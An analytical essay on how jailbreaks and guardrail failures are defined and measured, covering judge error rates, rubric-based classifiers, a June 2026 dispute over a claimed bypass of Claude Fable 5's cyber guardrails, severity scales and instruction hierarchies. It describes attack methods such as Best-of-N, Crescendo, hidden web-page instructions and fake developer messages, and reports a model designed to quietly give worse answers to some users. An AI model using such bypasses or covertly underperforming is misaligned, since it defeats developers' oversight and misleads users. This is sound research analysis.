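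The judges had little trouble spotting violations of some statements in OpenAI's specification, such as the one saying that refusals should typically be one sentence long and never preachy. Another statement told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and acknowledge their lack of expertise. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording, since CPR prevents imminent harm. The judges may have applied the text correctly and still missed what OpenAI intended, so even perfect agreement about a document wouldn't guarantee that it states the intended behavior.

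### What a judge's mistakes do to a count

A judge can make mistakes even when the policy is clear. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, and 5% of them break the policy. A judge catches 90% of these violations but also wrongly flags 4% of the acceptable outputs. It flags 450 of the 500 violations and 380 of the 9,500 acceptable outputs, or 830 in all. The measured violation rate is 8.3% instead of 5%, and about 46% of the flags are wrong.

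The 4% error rate has such a large effect because acceptable outputs outnumber violations 19 to 1. The table shows the same judge at other true violation rates.

| Outputs that break the policy | Rate the judge reports | Share of its flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 81% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 46% |
| 20% | 21.2% | 15% |
| 50% | 47.0% | 4% |

The judge also makes improvements look smaller than they are. If a developer halved the true rate from 5% to 2.5%, the reported rate would fall only from 8.3% to about 6.2%.

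We can correct for this if we know how often the judge errs. If *p* is the true rate, *q* the reported rate, *c* the share of violations the judge catches and *a* the share of acceptable outputs it wrongly flags, then

*q* = *cp* + *a*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*q* − *a*)/(*c* − *a*)

Here, (0.083 − 0.04)/(0.90 − 0.04) gives back 0.05. To find *c* and *a*, someone has to compare the judge's decisions with a better standard, usually human decisions. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) did this for a judge based on GPT-4, which wrongly flagged 4.8% of acceptable answers and missed 13.2% of violations. If 5% of answers were violations, that judge would flag 8.9% of answers, and about half of those flags would be wrong.

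The correction assumes that *c* and *a* stay the same under attack, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that they don't. The study collected 6,642 human labels for four models' answers to harmful requests, some plainly worded and some altered by common attacks. On a subset in which half the answers were harmful, the four judges tested did only slightly better than a coin toss on average. The sample was unusually hard because it included only answers that another automated judge had flagged, which excluded most of the obvious refusals. But a researcher would also be likely to report those flagged answers as successful jailbreaks.

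Some attacks unintentionally exploit a judge's mistakes. Best-of-N, for example, tries thousands of slightly garbled versions of a request and keeps any answer that the judge flags as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 4% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. In one of the study's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers corrected for wrong flags and the lowest afterwards.

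Using several judges didn't solve the problem. On some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, especially if they are language models with similar training.

The human labelers did much better. They used a written five-level scale, from outright refusal to full compliance, and counted level 3 and above as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 assignments by hired labelers and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels. A person with a written scale can thus fairly easily judge answers that are hard for a program to judge. However, the scale measured whether the model complied, even if its instructions would have failed in practice, so a policy concerned with real danger would require a harder judgment.

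### Making a standard usable

Anthropic tried to reduce disagreement by writing more specific rules and grading answers point by point. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not content about acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote examples for each category, and the company used them to train classifiers that screen both user inputs and model outputs. Including permitted categories helps limit refusals of harmless requests.

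The constitution defines which subjects are restricted, but an answer on a restricted subject can be vague or detailed. A language model wrote a rubric for each question, listing points that would suggest a successful extraction of harmful information. A grader then gave each answer credit for the points it contained. One sample answer scored 6 out of 12, even though it was in French.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and fixed ten questions in advance, much as OpenAI later did for its Bio Bounty. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. When Anthropic required a level of detail similar to the unrestricted model's, nobody got more than six. The number of successful answers depends on the threshold, but two graders using the same threshold and rubric should reach similar totals.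 Both could still be wrong about the danger, for instance if an answer used a method the rubric's author hadn't thought of.

Rubrics seem to help people agree. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators checked each of 90 chatbot responses for one named violation. Kappa was 0.76 between pairs of people and 0.71 between people and a language model judge. Im's annotators had to judge a whole episode against a whole policy, and they reached 0.306 on policy compliance. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but looking for one specified fault is surely easier than deciding whether anything went wrong.

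MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, uses a stricter rule for labeling attacks. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) sort prompts by how they manipulate a model and require each prompt to go in exactly one of the taxonomy's lowest-level categories. Without such a rule, one annotator might label a prompt that combines role-play with an encoded request as role-play, while another labels it as encoding. Two organizations could then report different results for the same attacks.

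This taxonomy doesn't determine whether the resulting answer is harmful, but developers could use a similar rule for policies. If a specification stated which principle takes priority when "assume best intentions" conflicts with a safety restriction, people would be more likely to agree on what it requires, even if they disliked the result.

### Whether anyone could judge perfectly

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than earlier problems in adversarial machine learning, and that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress.

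The number of errors a developer finds also depends on how hard it is to find attacks. Someone attacking an image classifier can calculate which small changes to the pixels will increase its error. Text can't be changed smoothly like pixels, and Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated searches do. If a developer finds few false negatives, the guardrail may be strong, or the attackers may not have been very good.

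For evaluation, researchers commonly use a language model to decide what counts as harmful, and Rando and colleagues object that this is circular. Many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. Rao and colleagues found with GPT-4 that attacks can also fool the judges. Kim and colleagues showed for toxicity that a defense that copies the judge can get a perfect score. Human judges aren't always reliable either, because someone without expertise can't easily tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work.

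That last example is a problem of knowledge, since the instructions would either work or fail and an explosives expert might be able to say which. The parent's science curriculum raises a problem of definition, because two people could know every relevant fact about the answer and still disagree about whether it complied with the specification. Only problems of definition threaten the idea that a policy can supply ground truth.

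In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect automated judges to remain imperfect. They define a judge as a function that takes a malicious request and a model's answer and decides whether the answer is unsafe. They write that a perfect judge would be equivalent to a solution to the jailbreak problem. A developer could use it as a filter, like the word search in the Purple Problem. So as long as jailbreaks remain a problem, researchers are presumably measuring them with judges that make mistakes.

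This argument applies only to judges that a developer could use as filters. A standard can be reliable without providing a defense. Three biologists who spent a week on each doubtful answer and always reached the right conclusion would supply an excellent ground truth for a study of 200 answers, but a chatbot could not keep its users waiting that long. Boreiko and colleagues' judge, like the one Xu and colleagues use, also needs the attacker's original request, which a live filter may not have.

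### A clear center and an uncertain edge

Courts apply rules that nobody can state exactly, but people still say that someone broke the law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained this by distinguishing a rule's "core of settled meaning" from a "penumbra of debatable cases" (1958 article, quoted in *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, 2025). His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, toy cars or a tank in a war memorial (*Closing the Loop*, 2026). Hart thought a court has to use its discretion in such cases.

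*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes Hart, who attributed the uncertainty partly to "our relative ignorance of fact" and partly to "our relative indeterminacy of aim". The people who wrote the park rule may never have imagined an electric scooter. They may also not have decided whether they cared more about quiet or about letting people get around. A developer writing a chatbot policy has both problems. Users will ask for things nobody foresaw, and some of those requests will force choices the developer hasn't yet made.

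On this view, a policy can supply ground truth for its clear cases, just as spam labels can even though people disagree about whether gray mail is spam. A chatbot that writes working ransomware for a self-described extortionist has broken any policy against malware. People reading the same policy might disagree about whether the chatbot may explain in some detail how ransomware spreads between computers.

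If Hart's picture fits chatbots, people and models should agree much more about some subjects than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the same answers and asked whether each answer was safe. For English requests about violence and similar harms, the models' agreement (alpha) was 0.60. For requests involving automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, it was −0.04, slightly worse than chance.

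The difference is large and in the expected direction, but part of it has other causes. The model that wrote the answers mostly refused the violent requests or gave standard disclaimers, and judges can easily agree that a refusal is safe. The judges also had no developer's policy to apply. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, called most of the regulated advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The other judges didn't apply that rule, and a written policy might have resolved the disagreement.

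*ShallowDefend* (2026) compared several judges of jailbreaks and found that they broadly agreed on what a jailbreak is but disagreed on a substantial fraction of individual answers. It warns against treating any single judge's success rate as ground truth. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had two models apply the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, and they usually chose the same label. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. For example, one labeled a post "intolerance" because it targeted Christians, and the other chose "rude" because of its crude language. Both models objected to the post, so this disagreement matters less if we only want to know whether it broke the policy.

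The conflicts that Zhang and colleagues found are harder to fit into Hart's distinction. A request can fall clearly under both a rule about assuming good intentions and a safety rule. Because neither rule is vague, clearer definitions wouldn't help, and the developer has to decide which rule takes priority.

Automated judges also fail on clear cases. In 11 of Im's episodes, an agent changed a customer's data when the policy didn't allow any change, for instance by canceling a reservation. The human annotators confirmed all 11 as errors. A language model judge passed at least 10 of them, even when it had the policy document. A judge based on a stronger model passed 6 without the document. When given the document, it caught all 11 but also rejected most of the correct episodes. A simple program caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a change and whether one had occurred, but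 it needed the benchmark's answer key.

These failures are evidence about the judges, not the policy, because people could identify the errors. But they mean a developer can't assume an automated count is reliable, even for clear cases.

Attackers make uncertain cases more important than their share of ordinary traffic suggests. A gradual attack like Crescendo can reach a point where reasonable people disagree about whether the policy still allows an answer. If the model stops helping one message later than some of them would like, it is hard to say that the attack caused an error.

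Developers can reduce the number of such cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that legal systems have ways to deal with ambiguity both when people write rules and when they apply them, while the usual methods for training AI systems have neither. The paper tests two methods, one that gives models instructions based on the principles courts use to interpret statutes and one that automatically rewrites rules until models apply them more consistently. Both showed initial promise. But consistent application isn't enough if the rule itself is wrong, as the one about CPR apparently was.

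## Which version of the policy counts: the Claude Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

Developers also revise their policies, so an answer that breaks the rules in June may be allowed by December. Anyone who calls a jailbreak an error has to say which version of the policy it broke. This mattered in June 2026, when the US government restricted Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, over an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic, the government and an outside expert who had read the research disagreed about whether anyone had jailbroken the model.

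### Release, suspension and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, alongside Claude Mythos 5. The two are the same underlying model with different guardrails. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so it gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public. If its classifiers blocked a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered instead.

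Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 could be jailbroken. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the US think tank CNAS, Anthropic reported in the model's documentation that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on Thursday evening about a report in which Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's guardrails. Amazon has not confirmed this. Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

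A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. It had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the department had previously held that remote access to software was not an export. Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, but gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

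On June 26 the department let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as basing the withdrawal on the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the researchers' technique, so Lutnick was judging different guardrails from those Amazon had tested. We can't tell from his decision whether the government had changed its mind about the earlier ones.

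### Three accounts of one report

Amazon's researchers tested the models on open-source code with known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted some. Anthropic says Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried other models, several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

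On the night of the directive, Anthropic described the finding as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It said this should not be cause to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. According to Axios, its officials had also told the administration that the report did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By June 30 the company was calling the technique a borderline "bypass" that had unlocked routine defensive work, which the guardrails block out of caution. It had conceded that the researchers got past a guardrail, but still denied that they had obtained anything dangerous.

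The administration's argument was based on what the bypass might let people do. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote on June 13 that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes his account, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Anthropic argued that other models could do the same, but this did not persuade officials, according to Fortune (2026).

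Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). That is a judgment about the model's abilities and who might gain access to them. In these statements, neither Kessler nor Sacks said which of the answers Fable 5 should have withheld.

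Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the report at Anthropic's request and rejected the word "jailbreak". In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had asked for the kind of work defenders do every day, and that turning the results into scripts for testing the repairs took several manual steps. She concluded, "That is not a guardrail bypass." She also told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

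Yet Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails" to reach the underlying model's abilities (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*). Her two statements can both be true if the researchers tried to defeat a guardrail but received only answers that Anthropic was willing to give. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends scoring what the user asked for separately from what the model gave back, so the researchers' purpose would not determine whether the answer was wrong.

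But Fable 5 had refused an earlier request about the same code. If that refusal was correct, getting much the same information with a different request looks like a jailbreak. If the refusal was a false positive, the second answer gave the researchers what they should have received the first time. Which reading is right depends on what Anthropic meant the classifiers to block.

### Blocked, but not prohibited

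The most detailed answer is the list of four categories of cybersecurity request that Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends the classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removing stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
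| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known vulnerabilities, analyzing malware | Allow, though the safety margin catches some |

The categories depend on more than how suspicious a request sounds. Defenders regularly need some of the prohibited activities, such as practicing how to evade antivirus software, but Anthropic blocks them because attackers gain much more from them.

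The safety margin covers much of the third row and some of the fourth, including many benign uses that Anthropic "would prefer to allow".

Suppose that Amazon's researchers got only as far as the margin. In that case, Anthropic intended the classifier to block their request, but would have wanted the model to help if it had known exactly what they were doing.

A railway might put up a barrier six feet from the edge of a platform. Someone who climbs over it and stands just beyond it has defeated the barrier but has not fallen on the track, so it would be odd to record the incident as a fall.

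Under NIST's definition of system integrity, a jailbreak into the margin can be a violation, because someone deliberately kept the classifier from performing its function, which was to stop everything that looked like this request. It is not an integrity attack in the older sense, because the attacker has not passed off anything harmful as harmless. In the notation for guardrails, Anthropic meant *f* to be 1 for a request whose *y* was 0. On this reading, Sacks and Moussouris could both be partly right, since a guardrail failed but the model did nothing it shouldn't have done.

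Given the barrier, the government might have worried even about an innocuous result, because a technique that reaches the margin might reach further. Anthropic says this technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. But the researchers had tested it on known and planted vulnerabilities, so their results provide little direct evidence about whether it would have found obscure, unknown flaws.

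The exploit demonstration is harder to fit within the margin. Anthropic's list puts exploit development in the high-risk group, and its exception for things other models can already do covers finding vulnerabilities but not exploiting them. On a literal reading, Fable 5 should have withheld the demonstration even though Haiku 4.5 could write it. Moussouris describes the scripts as tests of the repairs, and repairing known vulnerabilities is benign. The same script could be both an exploit and a test, because one way to test a repair is to attack the flaw and see whether the attack fails.

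Using this list at all is also a problem, because Anthropic published it in July, after the dispute, and warned that the classifiers might change. It probably reflects much of what the company intended in June. But Amazon's researchers could not have consulted it when they decided they had found a jailbreak, and Anthropic had good reason to write it with their report in mind.

### The same request a month later

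After June 30, Anthropic's new classifier blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, so a request that Fable 5 had answered on June 11 would almost certainly fail on July 2. The classifier changed *f*. Anthropic was now willing to block more correct answers. It still described the work that the technique had unlocked as routine and defensive, so it had not decided that the answers were wrong.

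Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behavior and would only weaken the model for defenders by trying. The 99% figure suggests she was wrong about this technique, though someone might achieve the same result another way. She was right about the effect on defenders, since Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags benign requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. She argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this leaves organizations more exposed if they need the model's help but will never qualify for Mythos.

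A developer can also change what it counts as a correct answer, as Anthropic did within days of launching Fable 5. It had designed the model to quietly give worse answers to users who asked for help training advanced language models. After a backlash, it began openly sending those requests to Opus 4.8 instead, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A weakened answer that Anthropic intended on launch day would therefore have been a malfunction by the end of the week.

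### A rule that depends on other models

Anthropic announced those changes, but the scope of one of its rules changes without any announcement, because it depends on what other models can do. The high-risk group includes "high-uplift vulnerability finding", which means finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. Anthropic wants to block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 can find, because attackers would gain something new, but it thinks Fable 5 should help find and fix flaws that many other models can find.

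We can write this rule with a date in it. For a vulnerability *v* at time *t*,

*y(v, t)* = 1 if no other widely available model can easily find *v* at time *t*, and 0 otherwise.

When another company releases a better model, *y* falls from 1 to 0 for every vulnerability that the new model makes it possible to find. Suppose Fable 5's classifiers correctly block 1,000 such requests in June, and by December other models can find 700 of the vulnerabilities. If Anthropic has not changed the classifiers, they still block all 1,000 requests, although its own rule no longer requires 700 of those blocks. Someone who evades one of those 700 blocks in December gets an answer that Anthropic does not object to, using the same method that would have been a serious jailbreak in June.

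The value of *y* can also rise again. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks. If another developer had been relying on Fable 5 as its example of a widely available model, an answer permitted on June 11 would have been prohibited on June 13.

Anthropic also has to decide what another model "can" do. A model may be able to find a flaw but refuse to, and an attacker would then need a second jailbreak to use that ability. In its June statement, Anthropic stressed that other public models had found the vulnerabilities "without requiring a bypass". That suggests a comparison with what ordinary users can get from other models, which is the more sensible reading of "can".

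Awkwardly, though, opposite policies can both satisfy this rule, and which one is correct depends on what companies happen to do first. Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day and both adopt the rule. If both block a certain kind of search, each is right to block it, because the help its model could give isn't available elsewhere. If both allow it, each can point to the other and say that its own model adds nothing.

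The rule is still defensible, because a ban on everything Fable 5 could find in June would soon keep defenders from using Fable 5 for work that any attacker could do with a free model. But reading a conversation isn't enough to apply the rule. Someone has to run other models on the same code, as Anthropic did with Amazon's examples, and the result is valid only for the day of the test.

### Severity and violation

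Anthropic used the same comparison with existing tools when it drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. Ratings run from CJS-0, "Informational", to CJS-4, "Critical", and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Answers that only an expert could sort into good and bad score lower.
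- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The total sets a minimum, which assessors may raise but not lower. If capability gain is 0, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

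Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used Java software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model into finding it, the gain is zero, because every scanner detects it. Anthropic acknowledges that the model behaves the same way in both cases and that the only change is in the baseline of what other tools can find.

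A rating of zero doesn't settle whether there was a violation. In the Log4Shell case, the rating is zero and there is also no violation, because finding a well-known flaw is no longer high-uplift. But suppose a jailbroken Fable 5 writes a simple ransomware program that free models would also write. The capability gain could be zero, so the jailbreak would rate CJS-0. Anthropic prohibits all ransomware, whatever other models can do, so the guardrail's failure to block the program would still be a false negative.

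The two questions also depend on different dates. Whether an answer broke the policy depends on the policy in force when the model gave it, whereas assessors measure capability gain against the tools available at the time of the assessment. If Anthropic rated a June jailbreak again in December, the rating might properly fall to zero, but the June answer would still have broken the policy.

Anthropic has not always distinguished severity from violation. Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got Fable 5 to provide information on subjects including explosives, chemistry and cybersecurity. A spokesperson replied that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic said Pliny had only coaxed the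 model past its conversational refusals, without disabling the separate classifiers. It added that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information.

The reply may well be right about the danger, but it makes harm part of the definition, which rules out harmless jailbreaks. A few weeks later, Anthropic wrote in its severity proposal that jailbreaks sometimes unblock only "minor undesirable behaviors". By that standard, Pliny's examples from Fable 5 could be jailbreaks with a very low severity rating, if Anthropic meant the model to refuse those requests.

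Other organizations have proposed different scales. CNAS would rate a jailbreak by its universality, the danger of the content it unlocks, how many people could obtain or reproduce it, and its "depth". Depth is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also during long agentic tasks. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, though depth could matter a good deal for cyberattacks.

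In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, proposed a rating system modeled on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria resemble three of Anthropic's four axes, so the industry may be settling on a common way to rate jailbreaks.

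### Whether a version and a date are enough

An obvious remedy is to judge each answer by the policy in force when the model gave it. A driver who does 60 in a 50 zone has broken the speed limit even if the council raises it to 70 the following week. Likewise, a claim that someone jailbroke Fable 5 on June 11 could be judged by that day's policy, regardless of what Anthropic did afterwards. Oathout and colleagues advise testers to agree on what counts as a violation before testing starts, which would prevent either side from later choosing the version that suits it.

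For a rule like the one on high-uplift vulnerabilities, the record would also need to list the models Anthropic compared Fable 5 with and what they could do at the time. This is more work than saving a copy of a web page, but Anthropic has already done something like it by naming the models it tried on Amazon's examples. Anthropic would also have to keep a record of the classifiers' thresholds, probably in private, because publishing them could help attackers find requests that fall just short of a block.

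A dated list of categories would have helped with only part of the June dispute. Amazon and Anthropic could have used it to agree that finding easy-to-spot vulnerabilities was low-risk, but they could still have disagreed about whether a script that attacks a flaw to test a repair is an exploit. They would also have needed to decide whether a breach of the safety margin counts, because the categories and the threshold lead to different results even on the same day. The government was concerned about the risk of letting foreign nationals use the model, which no version of Anthropic's policy could have settled.

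Specifying a date helps even less when the policy relies on judgment. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also retired much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. Firm boundaries remain, and someone could check an answer against them much as before. But style rules, such as the old one on refusal length, were among the easier ones to apply.

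General values may well need fewer revisions than detailed rules, which makes the version number look like a more reliable guide to intended behavior than it is. For example, if free models learn to find a vulnerability that only OpenAI's model could find before, OpenAI would not have to change the Model Spec's wording on minimizing harm. But a model with good judgment might refuse to look for that vulnerability one month and agree to the next, and be right both times under the same version.

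## Whose intention defines correct behavior

Whichever version of a policy applies, it is usually the policy of the company that trained the model. Others also have intentions for the model, including businesses that build products on it, users in each conversation, and, if its weights are public, anyone who downloads and changes it. An answer that one of these parties considers an error may be what another wanted.

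Suppose a security company builds a testing service on a Claude model, and all its customers have agreed to let it attack their systems. The company wants the model to write exploits, which Anthropic's classifiers block by default. If an employee words a request so that it gets past the classifiers, the model does what the company intended but not what Anthropic intended.

A jailbreak can also violate the intentions of the business deploying a model but not those of the model's developer. A furniture store might instruct its chatbot never to mention that a competitor sells the same sofa for less. If a customer gets the chatbot to reveal this, the store's instruction has failed, but the developer of the underlying model probably doesn't mind.

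The developer's intention is a practical standard because the developer trained the refusals and can say what they were for, and because its rules apply to every product built on a model it hosts. NIST's taxonomy refers instead to the owner of the system, which would presumably include the furniture store. The user's intention would be a poor standard, since jailbreakers are users who get what they asked for, and almost no jailbreak would count as a violation. These reasons make the developer's intention convenient to use, but they don't show that the developer deserves to decide what counts as correct behavior.

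### Protecting an order of authority

Perhaps integrity could protect an order of authority, so that we would ask who may overrule whom and never have to judge what the model wrote. Kenneth Biba set out a well-known version of this idea for computer security in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Military computer security had concentrated on who could read secret information, but some information needs protection from tampering instead. Anyone may read a database of interstate transportation routes, for example, but sabotaging it could cause military logistics to fail in an emergency.

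Biba's strict integrity policy gives every program and every piece of data a level. Data has a higher level if sabotaging it would do more damage, and a program's level depends on how far its user is trusted. Three rules follow:

- A program may read only data at its own level or higher.
- It may modify only data at its own level or lower.
- It may call on only programs at its own level or lower.

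Suppose a program *s* reads a file *a* and then writes to a file *b*. If *i* is the integrity level, the first rule requires *i(s)* ≤ *i(a)* and the second requires *i(b)* ≤ *i(s)*, so *i(b)* ≤ *i(a)*. The same holds for a chain of any length, so information can never pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted destination, and nobody has to check its content.

A chatbot can't work under these rules, because it has to read what strangers type. MITRE's report treats a request for service as a kind of modification, since the request changes the state of the program that receives it. If the chatbot ranked above its users, the third rule would stop them from asking it anything.

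The report also describes looser policies. Under the "low-water mark" policy, a program may read anything, but its level then drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. An AI agent that had opened an unknown web page could no longer change its owner's trusted files. Biba thought this policy had "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program could lock itself out of files it needed and would have to restart. Under the "ring" policy, a program may read anything and keep its level, but it has to protect itself from corruption by bad data.

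The ring policy is the closest to how developers now train chatbots. In an instruction hierarchy, the developer's rules come first, followed by the instructions of the operator (the business that builds on the model) and then those of the user. Text the model comes across, such as a web page, has no authority of its own. The model reads all of this but should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. In Biba's design, a protected part of the operating system enforces the levels, whereas an instruction hierarchy relies largely on the model's training, which a jailbreaker attacks.

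A hierarchy can identify some attacks without anyone judging whether the output is harmful, as the table shows.

| Attack | Who oversteps their authority | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a web page tells an assistant to forward its user's emails | The page's author, who may not give the assistant orders | Where the instruction came from |
| A user types a fake message from the developer | The user, by claiming a higher rank | Who wrote the message |
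| A user gets a translation app to answer in Hindi instead of translating into Spanish | The user, by overriding the operator | The language of the answer |
| A user asks for ransomware politely, or in Zulu | Nobody, unless the request breaks the developer's ban | Whether the program is ransomware |

The user in the last row only makes a request, which users are entitled to do. They don't tell the model to ignore anyone or pretend to be someone else. A user who leads the model to the same program over twenty friendly messages doesn't obviously overrule anyone either.

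The developer's ban on malware seems to be an instruction itself, and the highest-ranked one, so any request for malware conflicts with it. But applying the ban requires someone to decide whether the requested program is malware, and the hierarchy was supposed to avoid such judgments about content. The need for these judgments is also why Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out when they trained GPT-5-Mini to follow a hierarchy.

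Biba's idea of integrity covers more than his rules do. His report lists "improperly invoking functions" among the ways to sabotage a system, which could also describe a jailbreak. But we can only tell proper from improper requests if we know what the system's creator intended. Although the hierarchy explains why the developer's ban outranks the user's wish, we still have to interpret the ban to know whether the user has broken it.

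### A model built to withhold facts

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and R1 tends to avoid questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square or to answer with the government's position. Suppose a user replaces some letters in such a question with numbers, and R1 gives an accurate account.

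If DeepSeek meant R1 to withhold that account, this is a jailbreak. In the notation for guardrails, *y* = 1 for the question and the accurate answer is a false negative, because "ground truth" here means what the developer wanted withheld, not whether the answer is true.

A company's reasons for a restriction don't change what its model is supposed to do. This holds even if DeepSeek only meant to obey the law and would otherwise have let the model answer. Companies everywhere write policies with the law in mind.

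In February 2025, the US AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 further trained to remove the censorship. If R1 1776 evades a question about Tiananmen Square, it is malfunctioning. Although R1 1776 started from R1's weights, a researcher counting the two models' errors on political questions would need a separate answer key for each.

### A model that does harm as designed

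In January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok often complied, and many of these users didn't use any trick to get past a guardrail.

If xAI meant Grok to grant such requests, the model's integrity was intact, even though the women in the photographs had good reason to object. Grok allowed what its developer allowed, so *y* and *f* were both 0 and the decision counts as correct.

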